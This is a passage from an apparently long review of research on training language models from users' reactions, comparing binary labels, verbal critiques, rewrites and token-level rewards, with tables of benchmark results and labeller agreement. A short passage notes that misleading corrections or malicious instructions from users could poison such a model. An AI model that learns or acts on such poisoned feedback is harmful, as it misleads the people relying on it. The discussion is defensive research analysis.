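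With the corrections, the labels worked well. The larger of two corrected reward models scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional reward model in the comparison. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can ignore style and choose the factually correct answer. The corrected model did worse than most conventional ones on RewardBench, an older test.

Peng and colleagues' results therefore support the worry about labels but show a way to deal with it. The fix required judging the work itself, because one can't tell from the user's words alone whether a refusal was justified. Training on those words instead of a label does not remove the problem. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train models directly on what users write next and warn that users could still reward evasive, misleading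 or policy-violating answers.

### What happened when Liu and colleagues trained on the labels

Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models. Vicuna-7B was already a chat model, while Mistral-7B had not been trained as an assistant. In one version of the experiment, they used only the labels, training with KTO and treating praised answers as desirable and criticised answers as undesirable.

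In the other versions, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to 20,000 of the users' requests, and the learner was trained to imitate them. GPT-4o-mini wrote *fresh* answers from the request alone, and *informed* answers after also seeing the original answer and the user's complaint about it.

GPT-4 then scored the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions that people wrote for it. WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users, and Liu and colleagues used 500 of them. WildBench scores can be negative.

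| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS: labels only (KTO) | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| LMSYS: fresh answers, random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: fresh answers, criticised requests | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: informed answers, criticised requests | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
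| WildChat: labels only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| WildChat: fresh answers, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat: fresh answers, criticised requests | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat: informed answers, criticised requests | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Vicuna's MT-Bench score hardly moved after training on the labels, and its WildBench score fell with both collections. Mistral improved a good deal with the WildChat labels but only slightly with those from LMSYS. The LMSYS labels gave the lower score in all four comparisons between the collections, as one would expect if praise from jailbreakers makes a bad reward. But WildChat also had better answers to learn from, since GPT models wrote them, while Vicuna-13B, an older open model, took part in more than half of the LMSYS conversations.

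It is unclear how much of Vicuna's decline the labels caused. Liu and colleagues did not run KTO with shuffled labels, which would have shown how the same answers affect a model when the labels carry no information. Training on old answers can make a model worse even without labels. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a more recent model, to imitate the answers in selected WildChat conversations without labels, its score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. KTO itself may also have contributed, because it damaged the model in the tangram game too, where other methods learned well from similar labels. Vicuna's drop of 1.7 points with WildChat could also be chance, since Liu and colleagues give only a single figure for each KTO result and their other WildBench scores varied by as much as 3.4 points between training runs.

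Mistral's improvement is just as hard to credit to the labels, because most of it may have come simply from learning to behave like a chat assistant. In the 2024 experiment, Mistral gained most of its improvement that way, from random conversations.

If negative labels show where a model needs practice, fresh answers to criticised requests should teach the learner more than fresh answers to random ones. On MT-Bench, the criticised requests were better for Vicuna and worse for Mistral. On WildBench, the random requests were better every time, although only one of the four differences was statistically significant. Choosing requests by their negative labels was therefore no better overall than choosing them at random.

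### Whether the complaint improves the answer

Liu and colleagues had expected the content of a complaint to be more useful than the mere fact that someone complained. On MT-Bench, training on informed answers gave the best result in three of four cases. But on WildBench, it always scored lower than training on fresh answers to the same requests, by 4 to 20 points.

They suggest this is because WildBench requests are detailed and clear. If a user asks for a plot and then for a label on the y-axis, the informed answer includes the label from the start, so training teaches the model to add something the first request did not mention. This may help with short, vague questions but make the model less careful about following precise instructions.

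They also used a reward model to compare the answers directly. Both kinds of new answer usually beat the original. Fresh answers won 81% of the time in LMSYS and 89% in WildChat, while informed ones won 89% and 84%. But when the reward model compared the two new answers with each other, the informed one won only 48% of the time in LMSYS and 44% in WildChat, even though the reward model was given the user's complaint. When it was given only the original request, the informed answer won 19% and 9% of the time. A stronger model answering afresh therefore did about as well as one given the user's complaint, and most of the improvement came from using a stronger model.

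Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison, but the model rewriting the answers was at about the same level as the one that first wrote them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the new answers and was then trained on them. It won 52.0% of comparisons against the original ChatGPT answers after training on rewrites guided by feedback, and 46.3% after training on answers written from scratch. The judge, OpenAI's o3, took each user's earlier conversations into account. On two standard benchmarks, which are not tailored to individual users, the difference was only about one point, although on one of them it was 7.5 points before correcting for answer length. Feedback seems to help more when the model writing the new answer is not much better than the one that wrote the old one, and when the test measures what a particular user wants.

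Jin and colleagues also found that they had to filter the data heavily. They dropped every rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. Training on the filtered data raised the score on the user-based test by 23.4 points, compared with only 2.5 without filtering. They attribute the smaller gain to harmful feedback, feedback that contradicts the user's earlier requests, and low-quality prompts. This supports Liu and colleagues' description of raw feedback as noisy, though Jin and colleagues are far more optimistic about using it.

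### The reply: planting faults on purpose

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback looks useless in such comparisons because the judges miss the problems it fixes. Their main evidence is the planted-error experiment described earlier.

The researchers started from o3's answers to 500 hard questions. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, spoiled each answer in four separate ways. It reversed a cause and its effect, removed an essential detail, replaced a name or number with a wrong one, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts loses its condition, so it deletes every account. Human annotators checked 64 of the spoiled answers and judged 92% to be clearly wrong.

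Two models then revised each spoiled answer with and without a short comment explaining the fix, and another model checked the results. As mentioned earlier, the comment raised the share of faults fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger reviser, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one, Qwen3-8B. (The paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8% for the smaller model, which is a similar gain.)

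An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the comment. It is a stronger model than either reviser. For the larger reviser, it chose the revision made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that choosing the revision made without feedback isn't necessarily a mistake, because if both revisions fixed the fault, that one might be better in other ways.

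So they looked only at the 205 cases in which the larger reviser had needed the feedback to fix the fault. In these cases, the judge chose the repaired answer only 54.6% of the time and preferred the answer that was still wrong 39.0% of the time.

They repeated the experiment with 1,000 real complaints from public collections of conversations. Feedback raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger reviser and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one, according to the model that checked the fixes. When only the revision made with feedback resolved the complaint, the judge preferred it in just 34% of cases for the larger reviser and 54% for the smaller. If the evaluators in Liu and colleagues' experiments made the same mistake, informed answers deserved higher scores than they received.

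### Why the judge prefers the faulty answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think a model has trouble judging the same problems it has trouble fixing. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only one revision had fixed the fault. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the fault itself without help, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback to fix it.

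Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, describe a related problem, the signal-or-noise dilemma. Feedback that differs greatly from what a model has already learned may contain something new or may be wrong, and the model can't distinguish the two. They assume this in their theory, so it is not independent evidence. If the assumption holds, good feedback is hardest for a model to recognise in the cases where the model has most to learn.

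Another cause is that judges favour polished writing. Revisers without feedback changed style more, while those with feedback changed content more. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also took revisions that had missed the fault and had the larger model revise them again. The judge preferred the second revision made without feedback to the one made with it by 57.3% to 28.9%.

*Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of bias in LLM judges, found a similar preference when it compared plain text with the same content formatted with headings, lists and other markup. Four of the five judges chose the formatted version in 73% to 97% of pairs, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The human comparison used only 30 pairs, but the gap is large.

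The judge could apparently recognise most of these faults, but often overlooked them once the reviser had polished the rest of the answer. In one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' own checks, the judge compared each spoiled answer with the original, which was otherwise almost identical. It chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of fault. Even if all its failures had been among the 205 disputed cases, it would still have been right in more than three-quarters of them.

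The bias also varies a lot with the reviser. On the planted faults, the judge chose correctly in 80.8% of the disputed cases when Qwen3-8B was the reviser and in 95.2% when it was GPT-OSS-20B, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried on a smaller sample. The title of their paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, is therefore too strong, because a judge can detect the benefit of feedback quite well when the judge is much more capable than the reviser.

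### How much of the criticism the reply answers

The reply shows convincingly that a correct explanation of a fault helps a model fix it, and that an LLM judge can miss the improvement. This weakens Liu and colleagues' finding that answers informed by feedback are no better than fresh ones. It does not overturn the finding, because the fairest version of their test gave the reward model the user's complaint, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge was not given the feedback. The reward model may still have scored polished answers higher, but nobody has tested this.

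The two papers also used different kinds of complaint. Before their experiment on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to remove feedback that would not help other people who asked the same question. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and only later mention that it should be vegan. The model kept 47.9% of the feedback, and a human annotator agreed with 86.1% of its decisions in a sample. Liu and colleagues did not remove such cases, so a labeller would give the pasta recipe a negative label even if it was a good answer to the original request. By Don-Yehiya and colleagues' count, about half of the complaints in ordinary conversations are a poor guide for training a general assistant, although they could help a model adapt to one person.

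The results from real conversations are also much less certain than those from planted faults. The 34% and 54% figures depend on the model that checked the fixes, and its kappa with human annotators was only 0.24 on real conversations, against 0.81 on planted faults. That model also checked each revision for new errors, but it mainly judged whether the revision did what the user had asked, which favours a reviser that has read the request. The user is always right about planted faults, but in a real conversation a revision that follows a mistaken correction could count as a success.

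Most importantly for the use of labels as rewards, the main experiments gave the reviser a full explanation of the fix, which contains far more information than a positive or negative label. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried a blunt comment such as "Wrong." on a smaller sample. It raised the share of faults fixed by about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller, compared with about 9 and 32 points with the full explanation.

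How much a model benefits from being told only whether its answer was right or wrong depends on the model and the task. *Seq@K* (2026), a study of how models respond to repeated feedback, told models only that their attempt had failed. With this feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher on two coding benchmarks than it did with independent attempts, because it could work out why its code had failed. For two other coding models, the difference was at most 3.3 points. On another benchmark, where a detailed rubric set out what a good answer needed, the average benefit across six models was 1 point. Critiques written with access to the rubric helped far more.

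These results concern revision, where the model can reread the rejected answer and look for the fault. In training, a negative label only makes the rejected answer less likely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they did not train a model.

The reply therefore does little to rebut the KTO results. GPT-4 judged those too, and a preference for polished answers may have raised the scores of models trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers or hidden an improvement in the models trained on labels. To find out, researchers would have to train one model on real labels and another on shuffled labels, then test both on questions with known answers. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this.

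## The view that the words should be kept instead of a single label

Even a correct label records very little of what a person wrote. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one critique that calls an answer redundant but correct and another that calls an answer compact but full of typos. A system that turns critiques into scores might give both answers 0.8, although the first needs cutting and the second needs proofreading. A labeller limited to positive and negative does worse. Marking both answers positive reinforces the padding and the typos in training, while marking both negative discourages a correct answer.

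Some reactions have no right label, such as two that Luo and colleagues mention, "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" and the purely emotional "I'm so happy". A labeller can abstain on these, but the learner then gets nothing from them. Luo and colleagues believe that such mixed or uncertain feedback is far more common than pure praise or criticism, though they give no count. They add that praise is easier to earn on a simple maths problem than on a hard coding task, so rewards from different kinds of work are not on the same scale.

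The argument is more convincing for one reaction than for thousands, because training on many labels can recover part of what each one left out. In the homework test described earlier, the student's dislike of bold text emerged from labels alone because the rejected solutions had bold text in common. Words can give the learner the same information in a single message, but keeping them justifies a more complicated system only if it saves enough data or produces a good enough model.

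*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), arranges training methods by how much they compress feedback, from those that keep whole critiques to those that reduce a judgement to one number.

### Training on answers paired with their critiques

Luo and colleagues keep the whole critique. They put it in front of the request and train the model to produce the answer that the critique describes. Incoherent answers stay in the training data, and the model learns to associate them with complaints about incoherence. Nobody has to decide whether a critique is positive overall. Once the model is in use, developers put praise such as "Accurate and clear" in front of each request, and the model writes the kind of answer that tends to earn that praise.

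Luo and colleagues call the result a *feedback-conditional policy*. For a request x, an output a and a critique c, it aims at

P(a | x, c) ∝ P_ref(a | x) · P(c | x, a)

P_ref(a | x) is the original model's probability of writing the output a, and P(c | x, a) is the probability that this output receives the critique c. When c is praise, the formula favours outputs that are likely to be praised. Luo and colleagues hope that the model can also combine lessons from mixed critiques, much as an image generator can draw a banana surfing on the ocean even if its training data contained no such image. For example, the model might learn to write concise and correct outputs from the critiques "correct but wordy" and "concise but wrong".

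In a second stage, the model answers new requests with praise included in the prompt. A critic then writes a critique of each answer, and the model trains on the answer paired with that critique instead of the praise. If an answer written to earn praise gets a complaint, the model learns to associate that answer with the complaint.

The critic in the experiments, GPT-5-nano, is a small OpenAI model that supplied both the words and an overall score for each answer. The table gives the average accuracy of the learner, Qwen2.5-7B.

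| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Critiques, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Scores (GRPO, a policy gradient method) | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Correct answers, then scores | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Critiques, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The critiques matched the best results from scores but did not clearly beat them. If a single number discards most of what matters, one would expect a larger gap. However, these benchmarks mainly check whether the final answer is right, which favoured the scores.

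The model learned distinctions that a score can't express. On one set of maths problems, it got 68.5% right when praise came first and 17.1% when harsh criticism came first. When the critique mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the model's answers contained code, compared with 22.7% under praise.

Luo and colleagues used answer checking, scores and filtering, although they describe their method as needing none of them. For the first stage, they selected one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which critiques counted as praise. They found that praise for brevity made the second stage unstable. The model wrote short answers, the critic called them concise, and training on those pairs made the answers shorter still. They fixed this by leaving out praise that mentioned length.

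Maths accuracy was only 2.5 points lower with critiques in the style of an ordinary user than with critiques in the style of a professional reviewer. But GPT-5-nano wrote both, so the user-style critiques were probably better informed about the mathematics than many real users' critiques would be.

### Comparing the model before and after it sees the reply

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the learner itself to interpret the user's reply. They compute the probability of each token in the model's answer twice, first from the conversation so far and then with the user's next message added to the prompt as guidance. The reward for token i is the logarithm of the ratio:

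A_i = log [ P(a_i | x, o, a_<i) / P(a_i | x, a_<i) ]

Here o is the user's reply and a_<i is the part of the answer before token i. The token's reward is positive if the reply makes the token more likely and negative if the reply makes it less likely.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for only YES or NO. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.88 and lowers that of the comma from 0.50 to 0.01. "YES" then gets log(0.88/0.80), or about +0.1, and the comma gets log(0.01/0.50), or about −3.9. Training barely changes the probability of "YES" but strongly discourages the model from continuing after it. A single negative label would have lowered the probability of "YES" along with the rest of the answer.

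The method can also ignore an unrelated reply without a labeller to filter it out. When a user followed an email draft with "What is 27*4?", the rewards were close to zero throughout. But some unrelated replies produced slightly positive rewards, so a change of subject can count as mild approval.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main benchmark scores, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding prompts. The researchers suggest that smaller models interpret replies less reliably. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval but lost 0.6 on the hard prompts.

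They did not train the same models on positive and negative labels from the same conversations, so the results show that raw replies can improve a model, but not that they do so better than labels. Liu and colleagues' disappointing results with labels can't supply that comparison, because they came from older models and mostly different tests.

### Using the complaint to write a better answer

Jin and colleagues turn each complaint into a pair of answers. In WildChat, 26.5% of user messages repeat an earlier request with some feedback, about twenty times the share that contain praise. The model uses the feedback in each of these messages to rewrite its answer, and DPO then trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. This gives the model an example of what to do as well as one to avoid. The training prompt also includes a summary of the user's preferences, which a language model compiles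 from earlier conversations.

This worked better than rewriting from scratch, but only after heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues also compared it with a version trained on scores, for which the model wrote several answers to each request and a reward model picked the best and worst without using anyone's reaction. The rewrites did better on the test based on individual users, winning 52.0% of comparisons against 47.9%. The version trained on scores did better on AlpacaEval, with 77.0% against 35.2%.

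Such a large reversal suggests that the two methods teach different things. But it is weak evidence on whether to keep the words of a reaction or reduce them to a label, because the reward model scored the answers without using the reactions. The version trained on scores also kept generating new answers during training, while the rewrites were fixed in advance.

In another experiment, simulated users responded to 10,000 incorrect maths solutions with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but never supplied the correction. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The comments were unusually reliable because human annotators had already identified the faulty steps. Jin and colleagues did not test what the model would have learned without those annotations.

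### Putting labels on parts of the work

If the location of a fault is what matters most, a system can keep positive and negative labels but attach them to smaller pieces. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, a different group from the one behind OpenClaw-RL, do this for passages of text. GPT-4o reads an output, reasons about it, writes a critique and quotes the good and poor passages. A smaller model learns to do the same and then supplies the rewards during training. Each token in a good passage gets +1, each token in a poor one gets −1, and the rest get 0. In simplified form, the update is

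θ ← θ + η · Σ_t δ_t · ∇ log P(a_t | x, a_<t; θ)

where δ_t is the reward for token t. It replaces the single R that the whole output shared in the update given earlier.

In one example, a program had to check whether two strings of brackets balance when joined in either order, but it never joined them. A conventional reward model gave the program a score of −2, which does not show where the mistake is. The Text2Grad model marked the faulty loop and named the two missing checks.

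Wang and colleagues compared Text2Grad with PPO, a common policy gradient method, which received one score per output. On four coding tests, Text2Grad averaged 66.1% and PPO 62.5%, up from 61.1% before training. Text2Grad also did better at summarising Reddit posts and at answering general questions, where it won 34.7% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and PPO won 32.4%.

The advantage depended on good labels. When GPT-4o marked passages without reasoning first, the coding average fell to 59.2%, below the untrained model's score. Labelling about 70% of the tokens instead of 30% also gave poor results on the summaries, because most of the labels fell on function words that had little to do with quality.

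Even the better version made many errors. GPT-4o had marked as negative 84% of the tokens that the smaller model marked negative in code, 58% in summaries and 46% in general answers. Some of the rest were neutral, and marking a neutral token negative does less harm than marking a positive one negative. A language model also wrote the critiques in the main experiments, so these results are better evidence for using LLMs as detailed judges than for using them to read users' reactions.

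Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, used comments from 26 people who watched an agent move across a grid containing household objects. The participants could see a target path the agent had to discover. One approved the first two steps and then told the agent to pass above the clock and through the toilet. GPT-4o turned such comments into good or bad labels on individual squares, including squares the agent had not visited. The table shows how often the agent followed the path exactly after four rounds of feedback.

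| Feedback | Exact paths |
|---|---|
| Comments turned into labels on squares, with instructions for participants | 25.5% |
| The same, without instructions | 0% |
| One sentiment score per comment | 0% |
| Choosing the better of two paths | 0% |
| True reward for each square visited | 25.0% |
| True total reward for the whole path | 0% |

The clearest comparison is between the two versions with true rewards, because neither involves reading language. Rewarding individual squares left less than half as much error as giving one total for the path, so a single reward can slow learning a great deal even when it is perfectly accurate.

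The comparison with sentiment is less fair. Participants in that group wrote comments on the whole path, such as "It is terrible", so the two methods interpreted different words. The program also spread the sentiment score over every square, whereas Sumers and colleagues' earlier learners applied it to whatever the comment was about.

The instructions for writing feedback made a big difference. When people had them, 70.6% of GPT-4o's labels were correct, but people without them told the agent to follow the grey path, which only they could see. Few chatbot users would read such instructions, so the version without them may be closer to ordinary use.

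### A label on every turn and a hint where possible

OpenClaw-RL uses both labels and words. The labeller that marks every turn +1, 0 or −1 also checks whether the reply contains a useful correction and, if so, writes a hint of one to three sentences. "Thanks, looks good" produces a label but no hint, while "you should have checked the file first" produces both.

The system then adds the hint to the prompt and compares the learner's token probabilities with and without it, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with the raw reply. Training adds this signal to the ordinary label reward. Some hints change the probabilities so sharply that training becomes unstable, so Wang and colleagues generate three hints and use the one that best preserves the learner's most likely tokens. They also limit how much any one token can contribute.

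They tested the parts separately on three users simulated by the language model Qwen3-32B: the student from the homework example, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted warm comments. The table gives the average number of sessions before the agent's opening reply suited the user three times in a row, so lower is better.

| Setting | Labels only | Hints only | Both |
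|---|---|---|---|
| Three users training one shared model | 14.1 | 29.7 | 10.3 |
| Each user training a separate model | 21.1 | 29.4 | 15.0 |
| Shared model, larger learner | 15.8 | 29.9 | 12.5 |

Training on hints alone was by far the slowest, even though each hint contains much more information than a label. Hints come only from turns with a correction, so nothing reinforces the replies that users accept. Adding hints to the labels saved three to six sessions, but only when the hints were carefully selected. When Wang and colleagues picked hints at random for the larger learner, the combination took 16.1 sessions, no better than labels alone.

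For separate users, the combination was barely faster than Mem0, which took 15.1 sessions. Mem0 stores users' preferences as notes instead of training the model, but those notes take up space in every later prompt.

These preferences, such as no bold text or at least 100 tokens of grading, were easy to express and check. The simulated users had clear preferences and were consistent. Real users' corrections are more varied, and some are wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how much hints would help in a real product.

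### The case for keeping single labels

OpenClaw-RL's results support using labels as much as keeping the words. A labeller can score any turn that gets a clear reaction, even a brief thank-you, but a hint can only come from a reply that explains something. Labels can therefore be more useful overall because there are more of them, even though each one is a weaker, less detailed signal.

Labels also take less computation than some of the alternatives. Jin and colleagues' method needs a full rewrite for each complaint and a reward model to filter the results, and OpenClaw-RL has to test several hints for each correction. But Kleine Buening and colleagues' method needs no separate labeller and generates no new text. It only calculates the probabilities a second time.

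The most important advantage of labels may be that people can check them. A developer can compare a sample with human readings, calculate precision or kappa, and correct a particular kind of error, as Peng and colleagues did with complaints about justified refusals. With a feedback-conditional policy, developers can check the critiques chosen as praise, but the other critiques have no labels to correct, because the model learns what each one implies during training. Kleine Buening and colleagues can display their token rewards as a heat map, which reveals obvious mistakes. But an answer may have hundreds of these rewards, and a human annotator could not say whether a comma should get −3.9 or −2.

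### Whether keeping the words avoids labelling errors

Most of these systems still depend on a model interpreting the person's words correctly. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' system can attach praise to the wrong square. In OpenClaw-RL, one misreading can produce both a wrong label and a wrong hint. Kleine Buening and colleagues remove the labeller, but the model being trained still has to understand the reply. If it takes a sarcastic "perfect" literally, its token probabilities will shift in the wrong direction.

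Luo and colleagues come closest to avoiding misreadings, because their model can train on a critique without the critique first being labelled positive or negative. But their second stage still needs praise to put in front of requests, and they used GPT-5-nano's scores to choose which critiques counted as praise. A polite "thanks for trying" causes no trouble if the model learns that it usually follows failure, but it would cause trouble if it were chosen as praise.

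Luo and colleagues' method does not correct for misleading reactions. In their formula, the factor P(c | x, a) is the probability that an output earns praise, whether or not it deserves it. If they trained a model on the τ²-bench customers who gave thanks for botched bookings, and then asked it for responses that earn thanks, it would botch bookings again. The method assumes that feedback is not deceptive, but this does not rule out customers who are sincerely mistaken.

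Wrong criticism can do more harm when a model is trained on the words than when it is trained on a label. Suppose a model answers that 7 × 8 is 56 and the user insists on 54. A negative label makes 56 less likely but doesn't favour 54 over other answers. A hint or a rewrite that accepts the correction teaches the model to say 54. A capable model might ignore the user on simple arithmetic, but it has less information for judging a correction about the user's own files or an unfamiliar subject.

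In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections and malicious instructions could poison a model that learns directly from users, and they call for stronger filtering. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's reply, so that the model doesn't simply follow the reply, but they have not tested this. Jin and colleagues' filter removes some bad rewrites, but it brings back an LLM judge. A judge strict enough to reject bad corrections may also reject good ones, since the judge in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments often preferred an answer that still contained the fault.

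## How often a model's label agrees with a human's

A system that learns from people's reactions needs a model that understands them roughly as another person would. Researchers test this by comparing the model's labels with those that people give the same reactions. Chen and colleagues had crowdworkers judge about 1,000 turns from each round of the tangram game, using the player's next message to decide whether the player was satisfied. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the passages that Mixtral-8x7B extracted with those that one of the researchers had marked by hand. Liu and colleagues annotated 109 complete conversations message by message, then tried GPT-4o-mini with the earlier prompt from Don-Yehiya and colleagues and with a new one that included examples.

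Two other projects ran similar checks. The dataset *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4o to detect satisfaction and dissatisfaction in WildChat, based on nine signs of each, such as gratitude or a request for revision. Four experts annotated 50 of the conversations and agreed on final labels after discussing their disagreements. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) used a DeepSeek reasoning model to score users' satisfaction in programming conversations from one to five, and people reviewed the results.

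| Labeller | Data | Human reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS2-8B (Chen and colleagues) | Tangram game | Crowdworkers, who agreed 93% of the time | Over 60% correct; precision above 90% if neutral reactions count as positive |
| Mixtral-8x7B (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | LMSYS conversations | One researcher; kappa 0.65 with a second annotator | Precision 43%, recall 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini (Liu and colleagues) | Isolated messages, all containing feedback | The same researcher's labels | Feedback or not: 81.1% correct; 41.4% with the earlier prompt |
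| GPT-4o-mini (Liu and colleagues) | Whole conversations | The researchers; kappa 0.60 to 0.74 | Feedback or not: 41.6% correct; 31.5% with the earlier prompt |
| GPT-4o, satisfaction (*WildFeedback*) | 50 WildChat conversations | Experts; kappa 0.70 | Kappa 0.69, precision 73%, recall 74% |
| GPT-4o, dissatisfaction (*WildFeedback*) | The same | Experts; kappa 0.54 | Kappa 0.50, precision 83%, recall 48% |
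| DeepSeek reasoning model (*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*) | Programming conversations | Human review | Over 87% match |

### Why the results differ so much

In the table, a small open model's labels agree with humans' more often than GPT-4o-mini's do, but the two models were tested on different tasks, so the small model may not be the better labeller. In the tangram game, nearly every message responds to the move just made, so the labeller only has to decide whether the player liked the move. In an open conversation, the labeller must first decide whether a message is a reaction at all.

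The tests also differ in how much text the model reads. GPT-4o-mini read a whole conversation and labelled every message after the first. With the same prompt, it did about twice as well on isolated messages, each shown with only the request and answer before it. Length can't explain the whole gap, however, because every isolated message contained feedback. False alarms were therefore impossible, and a labeller that always answered "feedback" would have scored 100%.

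A labeller that always answered "feedback" would also have done well on the whole conversations. Liu and colleagues counted feedback in 271 of the 327 messages after the opening request, so it would have scored 83%, twice GPT-4o-mini's score. The mix differed again in the tangram game, where the early rounds had two or three negative labels for every positive one.

The two papers also define a correct label differently. For the precision above 90% in the game, a positive label counts as wrong only if the crowdworkers judged the player dissatisfied, so a positive label on a neutral reaction counts as correct. GPT-4o-mini's precision of 61.1% on whole conversations measures how often the messages it labelled as feedback contained any, so a labeller could do well on it while confusing praise with complaints.

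On whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini was right 55.4% of the time when it had to choose between praise, complaint and no feedback, but only 41.6% of the time when it just had to detect feedback. This is hard to explain, because merging praise and complaint into one class can't make a correct label wrong. The two figures therefore can't come from the same set of labels. The 55.4% is more relevant to training, since a reward has to separate praise from complaint.

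Definitions of feedback vary even more than the accuracy figures. In the 34 WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues annotated, 165 of 179 later messages counted as feedback. When Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, it labelled 17% negative, 1% positive and the rest neutral. Differences in reading skill could not plausibly explain a gap this large, so most of it must come from different rules for what counts as feedback. An agreement figure therefore means little without the definition that the people and the model were given.

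Only 58 of the 134 pieces of feedback that Mixtral found matched the hand annotation, but among those 58 it never confused praise with complaints. Many of the pieces that didn't match were debatable. For example, one user asked a chatbot how it worked, got a general answer and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the researcher labelled it a new question.

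GPT-4o's results on *WildFeedback* are the most encouraging for ordinary conversations, but its 91.7% accuracy on satisfaction makes it look more reliable than it is. The published figures imply that the experts found satisfaction in about 16% of the users' messages, so a labeller that never found any would have been 84% accurate. GPT-4o's precision and recall, both a little over 73%, are more informative. For dissatisfaction, it was usually right when it gave the label but missed about half the cases.

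### What newer models can read

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and current models are much stronger. They now agree closely with people on the simplest part of the job, judging whether a sentence sounds positive. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 501 sentences written by another language model. Ten people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7. The models' scores differed from the average human rating by 0.37 points on average, and agreement was about 0.96 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also works for scales. The level of detail in the prompt made little difference. VADER, the older tool that Sumers and colleagues used for their robot game, made larger errors on individual sentences than the models did.

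Reactions are harder to read because their meaning depends on what came before. In *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data* (2026), GPT-5 read group chats in which people were choosing a restaurant. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was a perfect 1.00 for listing the restaurants, 0.67 for listing people's suggestions, and 0.41 for their responses to each other's suggestions. GPT-4o scored lower on responses. People often respond indirectly, and both models fell well short of human annotators on implicit information.

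Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue*, found a similar weakness in 16 recent models. The models had to decide whether a user's message fitted the earlier requests, openly revised them or silently conflicted with them, as when a user planning a family trip with children asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. On average, the models found only a quarter of the silent conflicts and usually mistook the rest for normal conversation. Averaged over the three classes, F1 was 66% for Kimi K2.6, 62% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 44% for GPT-5.5.

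These scores don't measure how well the models would label reactions, because a silent conflict isn't a complaint. But a labeller needs the same skill when a dissatisfied user changes the request without criticising the answer. Current models can probably label "Perfect, thanks" and "That's wrong" reliably, but their accuracy on less direct reactions needs checking for each product.

### How far human disagreement limits the labels

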